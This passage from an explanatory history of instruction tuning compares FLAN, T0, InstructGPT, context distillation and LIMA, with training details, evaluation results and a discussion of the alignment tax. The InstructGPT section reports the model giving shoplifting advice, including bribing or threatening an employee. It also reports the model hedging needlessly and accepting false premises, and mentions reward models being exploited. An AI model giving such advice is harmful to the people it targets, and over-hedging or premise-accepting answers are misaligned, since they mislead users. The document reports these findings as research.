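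Sanh and colleagues offered two other explanations but tested neither. The first is that T5's architecture and its early training on filling in missing text made it easier to fine-tune. The results from Natural Instructions fit this, since BART is also an encoder-decoder model and improved with only 140 million parameters. But T5 and LaMDA-PT also had different pretraining data, and the two projects used different fine-tuning tasks, so their results don't show which difference mattered.

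The second explanation is that the prompts in P3 were longer and more creative than FLAN's. This seems less likely to account for much of the discrepancy. T0 got most of its improvement from one prompt per dataset, so a lack of varied wording would not obviously make a model of similar size worse than no instruction tuning at all. The style of the prompts could still matter in a way these experiments didn't test.

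The later paper *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) gives some indirect evidence about diversity. Zhang and colleagues trained small decoder-only models from scratch to replace one string of letters with another. Each instruction was a different replacement rule, and the total number of training examples stayed at one million, so more rules meant fewer examples of each. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply a new one, while those trained on 1,000 or more always did, with an abrupt change at around 400. The researchers also fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a harder task that involved replacing a word and encrypting it. When trained on few instructions, the model succeeded only when the right response was to leave the text alone.

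These results show that small models without an encoder can generalize to new instructions, at least in a very simple setting. They also support the finding in FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions that a greater variety of tasks helps. However, they have little bearing on T0's prompts, because most of those were different wordings of the same task, while Zhang and colleagues varied the task itself.

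Part of the discrepancy may come from how the two teams measured the models before fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues gave their untuned models prompts that OpenAI had designed for base models. Sanh and colleagues gave the untuned T5 the same natural instructions as T0, and it did little better than guessing on nearly every test, so its scores had almost no room to fall. Wei's models probably started higher and had more room to get worse, although nobody has rerun the comparison with matching prompts.

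The results rule out the claim that instruction tuning works only in very large models. It is still unclear why FLAN's smaller models got worse, because neither project changed the architecture, the prompts or the baseline while keeping everything else the same.

### Whether the models understood their instructions

A model could do well on a held-out task without understanding the instruction. If it sees two sentences and has to answer yes or no, it might guess that the question is whether one follows from the other, regardless of the instruction. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* Albert Webson was one of the lead researchers on T0, and Ellie Pavlick had given the FLAN team feedback on its study design.

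Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some were proper instructions, such as "Are we justified in saying that" followed by the second sentence. Others asked for a different task, such as judging whether the text was grammatical or was sports news. A third group put an irrelevant remark between the sentences, such as one about how long to boil bonito flakes for stock, and a fourth added no text at all. They reasoned that a model that understands instructions as people do should perform best with the proper ones.

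The 3-billion-parameter T0 did about equally well with proper and misleading instructions. The 11-billion-parameter T0 did worse with instructions for unrelated tasks, but not with those for similar tasks such as paraphrasing. T0++ was the only model that did better with proper instructions than with every other kind, but even it had striking failures. On RTE, it scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with a prompt to judge whether the text was grammatically correct. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model following the second prompt would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%.

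Webson and Pavlick also tested models, including GPT-3, that had seen labelled examples of the task. Every one of these models did as well with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. The answer words mattered much more. A version of T0 answering "yes" or "no" under a misleading instruction learned considerably faster than one answering "cat" or "dog" under a proper instruction. People would probably find the second combination easier, since they would only need to learn which animal stands for yes.

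Prompts with no added text did much worse, so the models weren't simply ignoring the prompts. Webson and Pavlick concluded that instructions helped, but that the models did not use them the way people do. They warned that an "illusion of instruction following" could be worse than no instructions at all, because users would believe the system had understood them.

This is compatible with FLAN's large losses when Wei and colleagues removed the instructions, because Webson and Pavlick mostly studied natural language inference (NLI), where the format of the input suggests the task. By contrast, a lone English sentence could be something to translate, summarize or continue, so the model needs to be told which. Consistent with this, training on bare inputs and outputs reduced FLAN's NLI score from 56.2 to 50.5 but roughly halved its translation score, from 30.7 to 15.0.

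The first study also assumed that people would do badly with strange prompts. Two years later, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* They collected 597 responses from crowdworkers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw one test question first, with no feedback, so that they couldn't learn the task from practice. For the misleading prompts, the researchers chose examples for which the literal request and the NLI task had opposite answers. In one example, a passage explained that a male rabbit is a buck and a female one is a doe, and a second sentence called a female rabbit a buck. The prompt asked whether the two had lots of similar words. The literal answer is yes, but the NLI answer is no because the second sentence doesn't follow from the passage.

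The assumption about irrelevant remarks was wrong. When the prompt contained a complaint about how annoying inflections are, people still treated the sentences as an NLI question and got 79% right, compared with 83% for T0++. Evidently people also guess the task when it isn't stated. Webson and colleagues came to consider this behaviour in models "more a feature than a bug", and so withdrew about half of the original criticism.

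When explicitly prompted to do a task other than natural language inference (NLI), people mostly did that task. T0++ and Flan-T5, a later Google model with similar training, tended to do NLI anyway, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was closer to people overall, but its behaviour varied from prompt to prompt. For example, when asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it gave the NLI answer every time, as T0++ did, while people answered the question.

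GPT-4's improvement could have come from more pretraining, better fine-tuning data or RLHF. Webson and colleagues couldn't tell which, because OpenAI had published so little about how it built the model. Their results still show that good scores on held-out NLP tasks are weak evidence that a model does what its user asks. In most of these tests, the instruction and the format of the input suggest the same task, so a model can succeed by recognising the format. An assistant often gets requests where the instruction and the format suggest different tasks, such as a question that the user wants translated, not answered.

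### Purpose, bias and harm

Wei and colleagues wanted FLAN to improve zero-shot performance and bring large models to a wider audience. Sanh and colleagues wanted the same kind of performance from a smaller model, and wanted the research to happen in the open. Neither team set out to make a model safer. FLAN came from Google, which could hope to profit from it. T0 was less obviously a product of commercial incentives, but it also depended on Google, which had built T5 and donated the computing time used to train every version of T0.

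In the FLAN paper's ethics section, Wei and colleagues raise two concerns. Labelled datasets can contain biases, which the model may carry over to tasks it never trained on. Instruction-tuned models may also need less data and expertise to use, which could increase both their benefits and their risks. The second concern follows from the project's aim, because making a model easier to use also helps people who want to misuse it. Wei and colleagues did not test FLAN for either problem, and they mentioned fine-tuning for less biased behaviour only as future work.

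Sanh and colleagues at BigScience did more than the FLAN team to keep potentially harmful content out of their prompt collection. They took advice from four other researchers on how to handle datasets that might contain it, and they excluded datasets built from forums and social media, including Sentiment140, a collection of Twitter posts, and a dataset from a white supremacist forum. FLAN used almost the same method but included Sentiment140 among its 62 datasets.

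The T0 researchers also measured gender bias with WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two people, usually identified by occupation. The right answer matches a gender stereotype in half the examples and goes against one in the rest. On the first of the test's two sentence types, T0 got 68.0% right when the answer matched the stereotype and 61.9% when it didn't, a gap of 6 points. The gap was 13 points for a version trained with one prompt per dataset and 10 for one trained only on prompts for the original tasks.

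The version with the 10-point gap got 67.7% right when the answer went against the stereotype. T0 did worse on these examples, and its gap is smaller only because it lost even more accuracy on the stereotypical ones, so the smaller gap doesn't show that varied prompts make a model fairer. Sanh and colleagues give no WinoBias scores for the untuned T5, so we can't tell from their results whether instruction tuning increased or reduced its bias.

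T0++ answered yes when asked whether the earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism. When asked to complete sentences about people's jobs, it made the man an architect and the woman a nanny. Sanh and colleagues published these answers as examples of problematic output. They had removed datasets they considered harmful, but this only limits what a model learns during fine-tuning. T5 had already learned from a lot of web text, and training on film reviews, news summaries and reading tests did little to teach the model to reject false claims about vaccines or avoid stereotypes.

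## InstructGPT and its comparison with FLAN and T0

FLAN and T0 learned from tasks that NLP researchers had already collected. OpenAI's alignment team instead trained InstructGPT, published in March 2022, on the kinds of request that the company's customers made and on people's judgements of the answers. In the same paper, Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data. People clearly preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the resulting models. The choice of training requests seems to have contributed about as much to this preference as RLHF did.

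### The first instruct models

InstructGPT was published after FLAN and T0, but its first version was older than both. OpenAI put that version into its API, the service through which customers send text to its models, in January 2021. Natural Instructions appeared that April and FLAN that September. The early version had only supervised training, on responses written by contractors. When OpenAI (2021) dropped the API's waiting list that November, it named the "Instruct Series" among the past year's improvements.

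OpenAI therefore can't have taken the idea of training on instructions from FLAN or T0. Ouyang and colleagues trace their method to earlier RLHF research, especially two projects from 2019 and 2020 that used human comparisons to train models to summarize text and continue it in a given style. They borrowed a little from multitask NLP, since their reward model started from a version of GPT-3 trained on nine public NLP datasets. But they kept this step "mostly for historical reasons" and got similar results without it.

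Customers rarely sent GPT-3 instructions, presumably because it didn't follow them reliably, so the first version needed contractors to write some. Customers more often wrote the start of a text for GPT-3 to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names with the third one missing. The contractors made up some arbitrary tasks, wrote others with several worked examples, and based the rest on uses people had described when applying for access to the API.

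Customers began sending instructions once they had a model that accepted them, and OpenAI trained later versions on these prompts. It used only prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a recurring notice told users that their prompts could be used for training. OpenAI also removed personal information from the training prompts and kept no more than about 200 prompts per user.

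An alignment team developed InstructGPT, but customers supplied most of the prompts and could then use the model. Ouyang and colleagues point out that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data to make them good at a specific job, not to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. The training itself could look much the same for either purpose.

### Three stages of training

OpenAI had tested its contractors on how well they spotted and handled sensitive content. These labellers wrote example responses for the first stage and ranked the model's responses for the second. The third stage needed only prompts. The training prompts came from these sources:

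| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Customers' prompts made up 80% of the reward model's training data but only 11% of the supervised fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning data also contained fewer distinct instructions than training examples, because the researchers built several examples from a single instruction by combining it with different worked examples.

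Ouyang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-3 on the labellers' responses for 16 passes. After the first pass, the model was already overfitting: it got worse at predicting responses it hadn't trained on. They kept going because people still gave higher ratings to models trained for more passes.

To train the reward model, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons. For example, if a labeller ranks four responses A, B, C and D from best to worst, the six comparisons are A over B, C and D, B over C and D, and C over D. Nine responses give 36 comparisons.

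The reward model reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and produces a score, $r_\theta(x,y)$. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to minimize the following loss, averaged over all the prompts:

$$-\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_j)\big)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are the responses from best to worst, so the labeller preferred $y_i$ to $y_j$ in every pair. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the labeller prefers $y_i$. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the labellers' choices. Dividing by the number of comparisons, $K(K-1)/2$, stops prompts with long rankings from dominating the loss.

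Suppose the reward model scores frog stories A, B, C and D at 2, 1, 0 and −1 (invented numbers). Three of the six pairs differ by one point, so the model gives the labeller's choice in each a probability of 0.73, for a loss of 0.31. Two pairs differ by two points (probability 0.88, loss 0.13) and one by three points (probability 0.95, loss 0.05). The average loss is 0.21. If the model swapped the scores of A and B, the average would rise to 0.37, and training would push the two scores towards the right order. A model that gave all four stories the same score would have a loss of 0.69.

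At first, the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together. Story A would then appear in three separate updates, and the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. Putting all six comparisons into a single update stopped the overfitting. It also took less computation, because the model had to process each story only once.

In a separate experiment, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labellers into five groups and trained five reward models, each on rankings from four of the groups. The models correctly predicted a labeller's preferred response 72.4% of the time for the groups they had trained on and 69.6% of the time for the group left out. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to improve.

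In the third stage, the language model writes a response to a customer's prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues maximize

$$E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

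where $\pi_\phi^{RL}$ is the model in training, with parameters $\phi$, and $\pi^{SFT}$ is the supervised model it started from. The first term, $r_\theta(x,y)$, is the reward model's score.

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the supervised model, and it grows when the new model gives a response a much higher probability than the supervised model did. The penalty discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward model with strange text that scores well. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.02. If each token of a 100-token response became 1.5 times as likely, the penalty would be 0.02 × 100 × log 1.5, or about 0.81, which would reduce a score of 1.5 to 0.69. People rated the outputs poorly when $\beta$ was either 0 or 2.

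The last term is the ordinary pretraining objective, applied to text from GPT-3's original training data. It rewards the model for still predicting such text well, and the researchers set its weight, $\gamma$, to 27.8. They called the version without this term PPO and the full version PPO-ptx. In the paper, "InstructGPT" usually means PPO-ptx.

OpenAI trained the models it sold under the InstructGPT name with what a footnote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* called a "similar but slightly different training method". As *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts, OpenAI later explained that text-davinci-002 had supervised fine-tuning on labellers' responses and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 in the same way and used PPO for text-davinci-003. The post's author had spent months attributing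 odd behaviour in text-davinci-002 to RLHF, and nobody had corrected the mistake. Anecdotes about the early commercial models' behaviour are therefore poor evidence about reinforcement learning, although human ratings did shape those models.

### Training GPT-3 on FLAN and T0

To find out whether public datasets would have worked as well, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and, separately, on T0++'s. FLAN had 1.2 million examples and T0++ had 96 million, so they sampled about a million from the larger dataset. They tried two training set-ups for each dataset and used the reward model to choose the best version. Both chosen models had trained on 896,000 examples. The FLAN model's score had levelled off after about 400,000, so further training probably wouldn't have helped.

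This was a fairer test than comparing the original FLAN and T0 with InstructGPT, because every model started from the same GPT-3. Labellers rated responses to customers' prompts from 1 to 7. The FLAN and T0 versions did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen opening text. Two of the researchers had found that text in a small competition, in which each spent an hour trying out ideas. On these customers' prompts, fine-tuning on 896,000 academic examples therefore improved ratings about as much as adding the opening text.

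The FLAN and T0 versions both scored below the supervised model, which was trained on only about 13,000 prompts. They did even worse against InstructGPT, which labellers preferred to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time, with a margin of error of 4 points.

Ouyang and colleagues think InstructGPT outperformed FLAN and T0 mainly because NLP researchers choose tasks they can score automatically, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. About 57% was open-ended generation and brainstorming, such as writing a story about a bear that befriends a seal, or listing ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Ouyang and colleagues also suggest that public datasets have too little variety in their inputs. They conclude that the best general model would train on both public datasets and customer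 prompts.

Some of InstructGPT's advantage in this comparison could come from familiarity with the test. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on prompts from its own users, tested it on prompts from the same source, and paid and instructed the people who judged it. The test customers were different from the training customers, but most had come through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees and their contacts, and they had written their prompts for an earlier InstructGPT model. Tk-Instruct may have had a similar advantage when it beat InstructGPT on a benchmark built by its own developers, Wang and colleagues.

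Ouyang and colleagues checked for some of these problems. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, and results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. These checks make it unlikely that InstructGPT had only learned the tastes of a few contractors, but they don't show how it would do with people outside OpenAI's customer base.

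Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) checked this comparison independently in *Self-Instruct*. They wrote 252 new instructions for tasks people might give a language model, such as help with emails, social media posts and programming. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 50,000 examples from T0's data or from Super-NaturalInstructions and compared the resulting models with text-davinci-001. The people who wrote the instructions rated the responses. Both academic datasets improved GPT-3, but text-davinci-001 did better than either fine-tuned model.

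The order was different on the academic test tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, where GPT-3 fine-tuned on that collection scored 49.5, text-davinci-001 scored 40.8, and GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0's data scored 37.9. This fits the idea that models do best on the kinds of request they trained on. Several of the researchers had helped build Super-NaturalInstructions, so they had no obvious reason to make its data look bad on everyday requests, although they did have a new dataset to promote.

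They had used GPT-3 itself to generate that dataset, expanding 175 tasks written by people into about 52,000 instructions. In a sample of 200 examples, only 54% had a valid instruction, input and output. But GPT-3 fine-tuned on the dataset came within 5 percentage points of text-davinci-001 on the everyday requests, and easily beat the versions trained on academic data. A wide range of realistic requests evidently helped even when many of the answers were wrong.

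### Realistic prompts and RLHF

InstructGPT differed from the FLAN and T0 versions in both its data and its use of RLHF. The supervised model helps separate their effects. It differs from the FLAN and T0 versions in its data, and InstructGPT adds a reward model and reinforcement learning to it.

Ouyang and colleagues write that the FLAN and T0 versions did "slightly worse" than the supervised model, but their direct comparisons suggest a larger gap. Labellers preferred the FLAN version to the supervised model 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8% of the time, so the supervised model won about 70% and 73% of these comparisons. InstructGPT beat the supervised model 73.4% of the time. By this measure, better data and RLHF improved the results by similar amounts.

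However, these percentages don't fit the reward model's formula, which assumes that each response has a single score and that preferences depend on the difference between scores. On that assumption, if the supervised model beats FLAN 70% of the time and InstructGPT beats the supervised model 73% of the time, InstructGPT should beat FLAN about 87% of the time. It actually did so 78% of the time, so the 50–50 split is only approximate.

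The supervised model's training data also differed from FLAN's and T0's in more than one way. Labellers wrote most of its prompts, so only a small part of its advantage can come from training on customers' own prompts. People wrote its responses specifically for training, while FLAN and T0 mostly reused answers from existing datasets. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test these differences separately.

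The contribution of RLHF is even harder to isolate. InstructGPT's training used tens of thousands of customer prompts that the supervised model never saw. Adding good labeller-written responses to those prompts to the supervised data might have closed some of the gap. The reinforcement learning also started from a slightly different supervised model, trained with two passes through the labellers' responses instead of 16 and with some pretraining text mixed in, although the researchers found that such choices made little difference.

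*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short response to the InstructGPT paper, suggested separating the effects of the algorithm from those of the preference data as a promising research direction. It also recommended the work to people who cared only about capabilities, because the method got so much out of a small model. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt 71% of the time.

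This makes it hard to say whether InstructGPT was an advance in alignment or in capabilities. OpenAI described the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit with prompts. Customers would have noticed a better product either way. People still disagree about whether RLHF's role in ChatGPT was good for safety.

### Truthfulness, toxicity and harmful requests

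OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they wrote and ranked responses for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the evaluation order reflects what they really cared about. Training for it would have required deciding which requests a model should refuse, and they worried that it might start refusing innocent ones. They left this for later work.

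The test of InstructGPT therefore differed from its training. It did best at not making things up. On tasks that should use only information from the prompt, such as summarizing an article, InstructGPT added invented details 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is the most convincing of the safety results because it comes from real customer requests. Customers would also notice and want this improvement, since a summary with invented facts isn't much use.

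The evidence on general truthfulness is weaker. Ouyang and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They report in the introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the results section they describe the improvement in human ratings as small, though significant. Automatic scoring had exaggerated the gains. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

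RLHF also taught the model to hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers suspect that this came from telling labellers to reward humility, which the reward model then learned to score highly. The model also sometimes accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state.

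For toxicity, the researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences, some of them already offensive, and had an automatic tool called Perspective score the continuations. They also varied the instruction. The 175-billion-parameter models had these average scores, where higher means more toxic:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
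| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT produced fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 only when asked to be respectful, by about 25% according to the paper. Without an instruction there was almost no difference, and when asked to be offensive, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. InstructGPT's toxicity changed more with the instruction because it was better than GPT-3 at following both kinds. This gives whoever writes the prompt more control over toxicity but doesn't make the model more likely to avoid toxicity on its own.

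The supervised model was the least toxic of the three, both without an instruction and when asked to be offensive. Its low toxicity may not mean much, because people also found its continuations the least natural and liked them least, which could mean that it often wrote very short or broken text.

InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on bias. The researchers gave the models pairs of sentences that differed in one detail, such as whether a mechanic was "he" or "she", and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the two. They used entropy, which is 1 for an even split and about 0.47 for a split of 90 to 10. On the gender test, GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. With an instruction to be respectful and unbiased, InstructGPT fell to 0.696, which counts as more biased, while GPT-3 rose to 0.796. However, the lower score doesn't mean that InstructGPT had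 become more stereotyped, because a model that gave "she" a much higher probability for mechanics would also count as biased.

InstructGPT's biggest safety problem was that it usually followed harmful instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with a list of other questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT suggested hiding the goods, switching bar codes, and bribing or threatening an employee. GPT-3's output was less dangerous here only because the model failed to recognise the prompt as a request for an answer. The researchers attribute InstructGPT's reply to their decision to prioritise helpfulness in training.

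These results suggest that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness do not necessarily improve together. The same training made the model much more helpful, somewhat more truthful and no more likely to refuse. Customers' prompts may also have given it few chances to learn restraint, since only about 7% of the prompts for the reward model contained sensitive content and 0.4% contained an explicit safety constraint. The researchers could not find significant differences between the models in how often they produced sexual or violent content for customers, because both did so too rarely.

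### The cost of alignment and the alignment tax

InstructGPT took little computing power to train, even with reinforcement learning. It used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for the supervised model and 3,640 for GPT-3, although these figures leave out the cost of the labellers. Because people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, Ouyang and colleagues argued that investing in alignment was then more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for their customers.

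There was also an alignment tax, because RLHF made the model worse at some academic tasks. The table has the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when they got no worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO-ptx (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what happens next (HellaSwag, % correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD v2, F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
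| Questions needing arithmetic or comparison (DROP, F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

F1 measures how much an answer overlaps with the reference answer. The supervised model's scores had already fallen on all four tests, so RLHF wasn't the only cause of the decline. Wei and colleagues had also seen a small drop on HellaSwag after instruction tuning without RLHF.

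The last term of the training objective reduced these losses by mixing in text from pretraining. It raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's and recovered most of the losses on SQuAD and translation. On DROP it recovered very little, and InstructGPT still scored a little over half as much as GPT-3. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the losses as "minimal". When the prompt included worked examples, however, InstructGPT scored 33.3 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 35.3. InstructGPT had evidently kept most of the ability but become worse at using it without examples.

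The researchers also tried increasing the penalty for moving away from the original model, which was simpler than training on pretraining data but worked less well. In tests with the 1.3-billion-parameter version, even a penalty 100 times the usual size didn't recover the lost performance, and it lowered the reward model's scores considerably.

Mixing in pretraining text doubled the training time, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that it could bring back undesirable behaviour from the web. Their truthfulness scores give this warning some support. When told to answer "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the large PPO model gave true answers to 94% of the TruthfulQA questions, while PPO-ptx managed 61%. These are automatic scores, which exaggerated PPO's gains, so the real loss may be smaller. Labellers' overall preferences hardly changed, so the loss would not necessarily have shown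 up in OpenAI's main measure or been noticed by its customers.

The alignment tax was negative for OpenAI's business, because customers got a model that people preferred for the tasks customers gave it. The remaining losses in performance were mostly on academic tests. InstructGPT is therefore good evidence that companies have a reason to make models more helpful and to stop them inventing facts. It is weaker evidence about whether companies would train models to refuse requests, which OpenAI had yet to do and which would have made the model less useful to some customers.

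Later measurements suggest that the alignment tax varies a lot between kinds of ability. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to the same questions before and after training. They counted gains and losses separately, because a model that forgets ten answers and learns ten others keeps the same average score, and they corrected for lucky guesses. In newer models, including Llama 3.1, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, which was greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge, and substantial gains in mathematics. Researchers were still working on the tax in 2026, when *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* appeared.

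The model may still have some of the knowledge they counted as forgotten but no longer produce it when asked, as seems to have happened with InstructGPT on DROP. Further training can also make knowledge easier to retrieve. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step recalled structured knowledge better than their base models.

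## How few examples produce an assistant

InstructGPT's supervised stage used about 13,000 demonstrations, and FLAN's data had over a million examples. Other researchers have got assistant-like behaviour from 1,000 examples, from 14 invented conversations placed in a prompt, and from a few hand-written rules with no training. If so little is enough, the base model must already contain most of what the behaviour needs. The evidence for this is good on tone, format and answering the question, but weaker on reasoning. Whether a lightly tuned model refuses dangerous requests depends a lot on which examples it gets.

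### Fourteen invented conversations

In 2021, Askell and colleagues wanted a simple baseline for alignment, so they tried to get a language model to act as an assistant without further training. They put a 4,600-word prompt before the user's message, containing 14 fictional conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate AI. Two of the researchers had written these conversations ad hoc, before the team had any tests to optimise for. A model that predicts text will tend to continue such a document with another reply from the same sort of character.

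The AI in these conversations never refused a dangerous request or resisted manipulation, but models given the prompt still often avoided harmful behaviour. Presumably their pretraining text included enough polite and helpful people to make helping with a crime an unlikely next line.

To measure the prompt's effect, the researchers wrote about 200 pairs of responses, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and everything else, and checked whether a model favoured the better response in each pair. They tested models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt raised scores, including on harmlessness, and made them rise faster with model size. But the tests were rough. The researchers hadn't tried to separate alignment from general ability, so larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt. The models also scored highest on honesty, although they made things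 up when people talked to them.

Toxicity followed a similar pattern. Larger models wrote more toxic continuations without the prompt. The prompt reduced toxicity, and when the opening text was already toxic, toxicity fell further in larger models. However, the prompted models also got a request to complete the sentence in a non-toxic way, while the unprompted models got only the sentence. InstructGPT became less toxic when asked to be respectful, so this comparison probably overstates the effect of the 14 conversations alone.

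Small models wrote worse Python code with the prompt, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters wrote better code with it.

Fourteen conversations may also have been more than necessary. When contractors compared the full prompt with one containing a single conversation, they preferred the single conversation 44% of the time with the 13-billion-parameter model and 47% with the largest. Askell and colleagues didn't run this comparison on models with no prompt, because those would rarely have kept to a dialogue format.

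A long prompt takes up space and computing time in every conversation. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would avoid this, but it doesn't have the same effect as putting them in a prompt. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on that list learns that documents tend to look like the list and doesn't start a new one with 64.

Askell and colleagues instead used a method they called context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as the original did with it. The training minimizes

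$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is other text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. In practice, the researchers ran the 52-billion-parameter model over text with the prompt in front and stored the 50 likeliest next tokens at each position. Half the text came from the pretraining data and half from questions and answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They then trained models of every size to reproduce the stored probabilities. The results were close to those of the prompt itself, although contractors preferred the prompted models about 53% of the time.

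The team didn't expect prompts to solve alignment. They worried that a model might only imitate people who seem honest, and so imply that it could do things those people can, such as book a flight.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known experiment with a small training set is *LIMA* (2023), by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

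Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants:

| Compared with | LIMA's answer at least as good |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |

These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 gave the better answer 57% of the time. LIMA also usually beat the same base model when the researchers fine-tuned it on 52,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset written by a language model. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, rating half as excellent and finding that six failed to do what the prompt asked. One group of the researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts and another wrote training prompts, but they acknowledge that the two groups had talked enough to share some assumptions.

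Experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA suggested why 1,000 examples might be enough. Training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't improve the grades ChatGPT gave the model's answers. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Varied questions from Stack Exchange also worked better than wikiHow articles, which all answered a "how to" question.

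The original 1,000 examples each contained a single exchange, and LIMA stopped following the prompt within three exchanges in six of ten test conversations. After the researchers added 30 longer dialogues and retrained the model, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. The model probably did not learn how conversation works from only 30 dialogues.

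Zhou and colleagues explain these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. A base model can write like a forum troll, a textbook or a patient teacher, and on this view alignment training makes it write like the teacher. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough.

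LIMA's success supports the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. The test prompts asked for things like advice, recipes and comedy sketches, where style matters a lot, and people may not notice missing knowledge in a well-written answer.

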